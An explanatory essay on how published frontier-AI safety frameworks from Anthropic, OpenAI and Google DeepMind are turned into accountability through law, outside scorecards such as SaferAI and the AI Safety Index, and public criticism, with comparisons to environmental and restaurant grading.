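# How published AI safety plans are turned into accountability

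## What AI safety plans promise and what accountability requires

A safety framework is a company's plan for which catastrophic dangers it will test its advanced AI models for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These plans began as voluntary documents that no outsider could enforce. Since 2025 several legislatures have written them into law, and outside graders, employees, courts and auditors have also tried to hold the companies to them. How far these efforts can succeed depends in part on what the companies promise in the plans, which is often less than a quick reading suggests.

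### The parts of a safety framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because its parts are easy to tell apart. It starts by listing the three risks OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To get on the list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Much of what worries the public about AI is less severe than that. OpenAI took political persuasion off the list in this version and now handles it through its usage rules.

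For each risk, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger duties. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" when it creates a danger with no precedent. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Before releasing such a model outside the company, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse and tighter security around the model itself. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

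OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and it sets in advance the scores that count as warning signs. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the weapon's release, and include questions such as how to troubleshoot laboratory work. If the results leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", for example a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. No score is decisive by itself, because OpenAI reserves the right to make a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

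The safeguards range from training a model to refuse dangerous requests to monitoring its use and limiting access to trusted customers. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and nobody outside the company has a vote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a similar arrangement. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects board members. Those two bodies have to approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already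 pose.

Every plan also allows its author to change it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the company's plan "a living document". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI's plan also lets it adjust its safeguards without revising the text. If a rival releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change its own requirements, provided that it judges that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change and remains more protective than the rival.

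### From voluntary pledges to law

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The companies promised to test their models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts, to protect the models from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could do. The pledges set no thresholds, so no test result obliged a company to hold a model back. That same year METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed tying companies' duties to the measured abilities of their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with the idea. Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

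At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later, and twelve had published a framework when METR counted them in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. The commitments contain no penalty for failing to publish.

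Legislators then began to require such plans. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois a similar bill in 2026, while the European Union's Code of Practice gave companies a way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine such texts, both binding and voluntary, in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found four duties in all of them: adopt a framework, assess risks, reduce them, and publish the framework. It also found that the most demanding American bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice passed. The states that acted have thus largely adopted a type of document that the companies invented, and the companies still write most of its contents.

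The companies have also begun to write separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework that covers the Californian and European rules. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary plan. Regulators may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

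### Why a developer cannot be its own enforcer

A developer writes its own safety promises, holds nearly all the evidence about whether it kept them, judges whether it did, and earns money when it releases the model. For example, in October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In the new version of the policy, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of testing to six months to avoid rushed, poorer tests.

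Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapse, its reason for the longer interval is sensible enough, and three days is trivial. But Anthropic set the deadline, missed it, judged the miss harmless and moved the deadline, and the arrangement would have been the same if the lapse had been serious.

Competition adds to the difficulty. Anthropic concedes that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Its 2026 policy rests on the collective-action argument that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the latter on its own. One objection is that this loosens the plan where it would matter most. But if the collective-action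 argument is right, it also supports outside enforcement. Anthropic itself writes that the best arrangement is probably one in which third parties govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

One argument for leaving developers some discretion is that the science of testing is young, so a rule that looks prudent one year may be pointless the next. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. That seems right as advice on what to promise, but it leaves open who should check whether the company keeps its promises.

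### Five requirements of accountability

Holding a developer to its safety plan requires five things: a promise specific enough to tell whether it has been broken, evidence that outsiders can see, someone with the authority to judge whether the developer kept the promise, a consequence that harms the developer if it didn't, and limits on changing the promise.

A single safety plan can contain both precise and vague commitments. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, which outsiders can easily check. It also commits to "strive to avoid" lowering its safety goals simply because it cannot meet them, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove a breach. OpenAI's biological threshold is fairly specific about the trigger, but the duty is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in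 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve plans with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant steps such as pausing development. Such wording makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do, or to tell later whether it kept its word. Precise commitments can also be hard to carry out. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin in its tests equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model, and the company later admitted that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence.

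Even a precise promise is of little use if only the developer knows whether it was kept. The public mostly relies on system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, and, for Anthropic, on periodic risk reports too. The developer chooses what goes into them. OpenAI may redact or summarise its results to protect safety or intellectual property. It promises outside testing of a model's abilities only if it thinks a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information important to judging the risk, or if the trust asks for a review. Otherwise, Anthropic decides whether to bring one in. At least 200 Anthropic employees see each final report unredacted, so they are far better informed than any journalist or academic.

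Accountability also requires that someone other than the developer have the authority to declare a breach. Any critic can allege one, and the company can disagree and carry on. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but its policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can establish that a risk report went through the prescribed steps, but is not asked whether its conclusion was correct. Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight largely missing across the industry, and seven of the twelve plans gave internal auditors no role.

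A developer found to have broken its safety plan has to lose something it values, such as money, staff, customers or permission to sell. Under the voluntary plans of both OpenAI and Anthropic, a confirmed violation leads to "appropriate and proportional corrective action", and the company decides what action to take. California has added fines. These need to be large enough, because a developer that gains more from an early release than it loses in fines can choose to pay them and release anyway.

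The remaining requirement is a limit on amendments. Banning them would be foolish because models and tests change so fast. It would be more useful to require a period of notice, a stated reason or the consent of somebody independent, or to have the old text still govern what the company did under it. Anthropic logs its changes and needs its board's approval for them, but its policy sets no period of notice. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and they warn that outsiders cannot easily distinguish adaptation from retreat when a company gives no reasons. A brief reason may not help much. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could describe either a tighter or a looser threshold. Readers can work out which it was from the marked-up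 comparison of the two texts that Anthropic published.

### How to tell whether a mechanism constrained a developer

A safety plan constrains a developer if it leads the developer to act differently than it otherwise would. Publishing a plan is weak evidence of this, since a plan is easy to produce and brings some goodwill. Complying with the plan is better evidence but still ambiguous, because a company can promise only what it already intends to do. The strongest evidence is a developer giving up something valuable because of the plan, such as by delaying a release, canceling a training run, or using computing power for monitoring instead of for building a better model.

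OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 contains all three and shows how hard they are to separate. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company tightened its security controls and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*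 reported that the company had concluded Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

These were real sacrifices, if OpenAI's account is accurate, and nearly everything known about them comes from OpenAI. It is less clear how much of the restraint the framework caused. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the signs of Critical ability in Astra and a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident would have given a developer good reason to secure its systems even if it had never published a framework. It is also debatable whether OpenAI complied with the framework. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards, but OpenAI paused the activities that fell short of the controls it was then introducing. The framework lets OpenAI decide whether that satisfies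 the requirement.

The evidence that an accountability mechanism changed a developer's behavior is stronger when the change came soon after the mechanism took effect and no other pressure explains the timing. It is also stronger if comparable developers not subject to the mechanism behaved differently, or if internal records, which rarely become public, show why the developer made its decision.

A plan can also work without leaving much for outsiders to see. OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal finding. If it starts early enough, the model is released on schedule and outsiders see no sacrifice. Anthropic similarly calls its published goals a "forcing function" for safety work that would otherwise struggle to get priority and resources. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from an uneventful release whether a plan changed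 a great deal inside the company or nothing at all.

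## How outside groups grade developers against their own plans

Researchers and campaigners outside the companies have tried to narrow this gap by grading developers on what they publish. A scorecard grades several developers against one list of criteria. A tracker follows whether developers have kept particular promises or changed their documents over time. The people who run scorecards and trackers have no right to see a company's internal records and no power to penalise it.

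Graders also differ in what they grade. SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, grades the quality of the written commitments in each company's safety framework. A team from Brown, Harvard and Stanford graded whether companies had done what they pledged to the White House. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices in general, including in areas where they may have made no promises.

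A company can score well on its written plan and badly on following it. Stelling and colleagues, who did the grading for SaferAI, point out that xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Because they grade only the text, they still give the framework credit for the promise.

### Making a scorecard

The list of criteria largely determines what a good grade means. Stelling and colleagues derived 65 criteria from risk management in older industries, whether or not any AI company had promised to meet them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments companies had made into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the original text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators,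 ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblowing policies and military contracts. For safety frameworks, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though its own reviewers assign the grades. Agreement between the institute's and SaferAI's scorecards on a framework is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

Next, the graders gather evidence. SaferAI's team read only the frameworks, a little over 100 pages. In an earlier round they also used system cards and research papers, but they stopped because some companies publish far more than others and because a paper may describe something a company did only once. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. They searched by hand, then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator to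 find documents they had missed.

The Future of Life Institute accepts journalism as evidence and also surveys the companies directly. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. In April 2026 the institute sent companies 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

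Each group scores and weights this material differently to reach a grade. SaferAI uses a seven-step scale from 0 to 100 percent and publishes the weight of every criterion. Wang and colleagues gave one point or none for each of 30 indicators and counted them equally, so a commitment with seven indicators affects the score more than one with two. The institute's reviewers give each domain a single letter grade and decide for themselves which indicators matter most.

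The graders also differ in how much of their reasoning they publish. SaferAI gives a score for each of its 780 pairings of a company with a criterion, along with the passage it is based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Wang and colleagues also justify all 480 of their scores. The institute publishes its evidence and the average grades but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

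SaferAI graded the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. Its 65 criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks; analysing them and deciding how much risk is acceptable; treating them with safeguards; and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and Cohere, which develops models for businesses, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. SaferAI has repeated the grading. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a July 2025 round that used the same number of criteria, and the Future of Life Institute dates the latest update to July 2026.

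It would be a mistake to read these percentages as exam marks. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop the practices in it. A comparison among the companies is more informative. The team took the highest score that any company had earned on each criterion and combined these scores with the usual weights, as if one company had copied the best passages from all its rivals. That imaginary framework would score 54 percent, three times the median. (The paper's abstract gives 51 percent. The four groups average 51 if the best attainable score for risk analysis is 28 percent, as in the summary, and 54 if it is 39, as in the results.)

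A typical company could thus improve a great deal by adopting commitments that competitors already publish, which makes it harder to argue that stronger commitments are impractical. The composite still falls far short of the benchmark, though less so in governance, where it would score 75 percent against a median of 20. Other industries already use risk officers, board committees and auditors, so AI companies could presumably adopt them now. The composite would score only 39 percent in risk analysis, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

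In the composite, the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria comes from a company outside the five leading developers. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest for its risk committee and its promise of annual external audits. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may find it easier to publish ambitious promises when it is under little pressure to carry them out. The same text would be more impressive in the framework of a company about to release a dangerous model.

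The scores also measure how vague the frameworks are, because SaferAI gives hedged wording less credit than a firm commitment. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for stating capability thresholds in numbers. Many wrote of "meaningful uplift", for example, without defining "meaningful". No company scored above 10 percent for numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Meta had the highest score for stating how much risk it will accept, at 22 percent. Yet ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. The frameworks are clearer about how companies decide than about how much danger should lead to a particular decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the documents are more useful for a company's own learning than for outside accountability.

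### From one passage to a ranking

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 listed among the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions" and overseeing how the company carried out the policy. Based on this passage, SaferAI's graders gave Anthropic 75 percent on the criterion that a company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. On their scale, that score means substantial detail with minor gaps. They could not tell from the policy whether the officer makes risk decisions or challenges the people who make them, and risk managers prefer to separate those jobs.

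This criterion is one of six equally weighted criteria on advice and challenge to management. Anthropic averages 39 percent across the six. Together they make up 20 percent of the governance score, which makes up 25 percent of the total score. Anthropic's 75 percent score for the officer therefore contributes 0.75 × 1/6 × 0.20 × 0.25, or about 0.6 percentage points, to its total score of 34 percent.

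Anthropic leads OpenAI by only about one point. OpenAI scored higher on identifying risks (32 percent against 26) and analysing them (28 against 21), while Anthropic was slightly ahead on safeguards (41 against 38) and far ahead on governance (49 against 35). If governance were excluded and the other three groups were weighted equally, OpenAI would lead by 33 percent to 29. Reducing the weight of governance from 25 percent to about 19 would be enough to put OpenAI ahead.

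No weight for governance is obviously correct, so the order of the top two is weak evidence of which company has the better plan. The broader ranking depends less on the weights. Cohere, for example, scored between 5 and 12 percent in all four groups, so no weighting would bring it near the top.

### Promises made to the White House

Wang and colleagues come closest to checking whether companies kept their commitments, but they assessed the White House pledges, not the companies' later frameworks. They covered 16 companies: the seven original signatories, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. The mean score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest at 13.3 percent.

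The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. This gap does not show that membership makes companies keep promises, because all six were also among the first signatories and had longer to act and to publish. The graders also accepted membership as evidence for two of the 30 indicators, sharing information with peers and taking part in a forum on risks, but these two are worth 6.7 percentage points and explain only a small part of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the pledges better.

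The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. The paper gives the average score as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. The difference comes from the score of one company, Palantir, which sells data analysis software. The text lists Palantir among the companies with no points for this commitment, but the table of scores gives it all three. This commitment has the lowest average either way.

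The ranking of companies depends on the weights here too. Google scores 77 percent to Microsoft's 73 when every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 74 to 72 when every commitment counts equally. The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws in a company's AI systems has only two indicators, so it has more influence under the second method. Microsoft earned both points on it, and Google earned one.

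The graders sometimes disagreed with the companies about whether a promise had been kept. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce, a business software company, cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but it got no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Each of these readings can be defended, and the White House had not appointed anyone to settle such disagreements.

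### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the newest edition of the Index in July 2026 and still listed it as current at the start of December. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. They were the AI researchers Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance scholar Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each graded only domains within their expertise. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

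| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
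| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers whether a company has a credible strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability, and "current harms" covers benchmark results, privacy and safety incidents as well as military use. Safety frameworks account for only a sixth of the overall grade, and that sixth reflects more than published documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks, but each received a D-, which the Future of Life Institute attributes largely to the Chinese regulations they operate under.

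Letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. The reviewers' written criticism can be more informative than the grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for instance, led with the panel's finding that companies had weakened their promises, including those to pause development, and gave the grades afterwards.

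### Following promises over time

A scorecard describes a company at one date, so if the company rewrites a promise before the next edition, its grade may drop without most readers learning which words changed. People who run trackers save dated copies of a company's documents, compare each new version with the last and publish the differences. They also record whether the company has met promises with deadlines, such as publishing a framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, monitors both commitments and document changes, and its allegation about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex became one of the first disputes under SB 53. METR compares companies' frameworks on topics such as when they run tests and how they update their policies, but doesn't score them.

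Comparing versions of a framework can reveal omissions that a reader of the new text alone would miss. Stelling and colleagues made this comparison when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the grading. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but the August text says "we may notify". xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. Its revision refers only to "historical rates" and gives no multiple. Google DeepMind also replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function".

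Such comparisons cannot show whether a company strengthened its internal procedures while simplifying the public text. Stelling and colleagues want change logs that give reasons, and they cite Anthropic's long public explanation of its 2026 revision as evidence that this is feasible. That revision also removed Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally, so a company can explain a change well and still weaken its commitments.

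Trackers also need someone to keep updating them. AI Lab Watch, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, was an early and detailed attempt to grade companies on their safety practices. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025, and a companion site on companies' safety claims on 1 September. The institute has since taken over part of the work by including Stein-Perlman's catalogue of companies' safety research in the Index and adding newer publications.

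A developer's grade also depends heavily on what is being graded. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI gave them 20 and 21 percent. SaferAI looked only at the companies' frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also considered other evidence. Meta's framework describes its threat scenarios in more detail than Google DeepMind's and hedges less.

A newer kind of tracker tests how the models behave instead of checking whether developers keep their promises. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported large differences in how leading models behave when they act as autonomous agents, with the worst results among open models, whose files anyone can download. These measurements do not rely on the developer's own account, but to use them as evidence of a broken promise, someone would still have to connect the behaviour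 to a particular commitment.

### Objections and the graders' replies

The most serious objection is that graders reward disclosure and may miss conduct. Wang and colleagues give a company that protects its model weights well but keeps the details private the same zero as a company that protects them badly. They reply that companies control their own scores because they choose what to publish. They accept that full openness about security could help attackers, but point out that at least one company satisfied each security indicator, so some disclosure seems compatible with good security.

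Stelling and colleagues give a similar answer. They chose practices that they think a company ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair defence of marking companies down for what they don't disclose, but the score still does not measure how safely a company behaves. They also concede that grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations. The Future of Life Institute likewise admits that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It fills some gaps with a survey, which also relies on the companies' own statements.

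Companies can also earn points when they have nothing to disclose. In the White House study, they scored highest, at 92.2 percent, on marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them. Many companies earned these points because they made no models that produce images or sound, and Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent, which would still have been the best result.

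Agreement between graders is another test. In the White House study, two people scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6 percent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin flip would agree on about half the scores, so 75.6 percent is about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team then settled the disputed scores by discussion. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. This review makes the scores more consistent, but the final scores don't show how far the graders differed at first.

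Disagreement is even harder to see in the Index because the reviewers' individual grades are secret. Two reviewers may also give the same grade for different reasons, since each can emphasise different indicators. The institute acknowledges a tension between consistency and expert judgement. A fixed formula would be easier to check, but its weights would be arbitrary, like those that determine whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher in SaferAI's ratings. The best protection is probably to publish the individual scores and let readers apply their own weights, as SaferAI's tables allow.

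Graders also have interests and opinions. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI, and its website lists the Index among its projects alongside a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still keep every promise in its framework. The institute replies that it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they alone decide the grades, but this does less to keep the institute's views out of the choice of indicators than out of the grades.

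SaferAI has a different conflict of interest, because it helped write the G42 framework that it then ranked third. It discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score, so sceptics can check G42's scores against the framework's text. Still, someone who helped draft a framework may read its unclear sentences more generously than an outsider would.

Vague promises are the hardest to grade. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even when the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. On the White House pledge to protect children, they gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The pledge set no standard of its own, so they would have had to invent a stricter one too. They question whether commitments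 this broad mean anything, and recommend that future ones state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

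## Whether bad grades and public criticism change what developers do

Graders cannot fine a developer or block a release, so a bad grade changes a developer's conduct only if customers, recruits, investors, journalists or legislators respond in a way that hurts the developer more than improving would. Even then, the developer may improve its documents without changing its conduct.

Customers have the most direct influence on a company. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told business readers that the latest AI Safety Index raises questions about AI suppliers, but warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Customers of the top three companies would gain little by switching, since all three got a C or C+. The catastrophes that safety frameworks cover would also mostly harm people other than the customers.

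Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessment can influence a company through its reputation, particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Recruits may therefore matter more than customers. But if researchers who care about safety avoid a low-scoring company, it ends up with staff who care less about safety. Investors can use grades to judge a company's exposure to AI risks, though they can estimate the revenue from an early release much more easily than the expected loss from an unlikely disaster. Journalists bring the grades to all these groups but do little to penalize developers themselves. Legislators can compel a developer to act, but they may take years or decide not to.

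### Evidence from polluters and restaurants

Companies in other industries have been rated for much longer. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied environmental ratings meant to help investors choose socially responsible companies. It followed several hundred firms and used the rating agency's decision to widen its coverage, which gave many firms their first rating. According to Chicago Booth Review's (2015) summary, firms with poor ratings went on to reduce their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. The magazine also describes later research, which found that rated firms cut emissions more when their peers were rated too.

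The best-known study of public grading concerns restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, though each city could decide whether to adopt the rule. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie analysed every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, along with the revenue of 13,544 restaurants and hospital admissions across California. They found that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards appeared, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than it would have with a B.

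Scores can also rise because inspectors become lenient, so Jin and Leslie checked whether fewer people fell ill. They compared admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and used other digestive disorders as a second comparison. The logic is roughly:

effect of grading = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

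The original study of restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles estimated that grading reduced food-related hospital admissions by about 20 percent. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reproduced that figure but showed why it probably doesn't measure the effect of grading. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same "effect". The original estimate also relied on the assumption that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they dropped that assumption and used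 the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title that illness had declined relative to central and northern California. They conceded that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether one county's cards could have cut illness by 20 percent across the region at once. The outbreak seems the simpler explanation for the decline. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners responded to the grades, but much less evidence that kitchens became safer. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure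 rules, notes evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

Few of the conditions that helped the restaurant grade cards apply to AI. Diners saw the grade as they chose where to eat, a dirty kitchen could make them ill, and county inspectors could walk into the kitchen. The pollution ratings are a closer comparison because the harm falls on outsiders and the ratings were aimed at investors. But emissions can be counted in tonnes, whereas AI graders rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. Leslie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers, if graded, might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor. If AI developers behave like the polluters, they are likely to respond to criticism mostly where improvement is cheap, and publishing a document costs far less than delaying a model.

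### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. It had also promised in Seoul to report its models' abilities and say whether outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, quickly called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory".

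Google DeepMind told Fortune on 2 April that a safety report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later, Google's head of product for Gemini said the model was an "experimental" release and that a model card would follow when it launched in full. TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

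Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared 22 days after the model's release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google published both documents while the model was still a preview, earlier than its head of product had indicated, so the criticism may well have sped up their publication.

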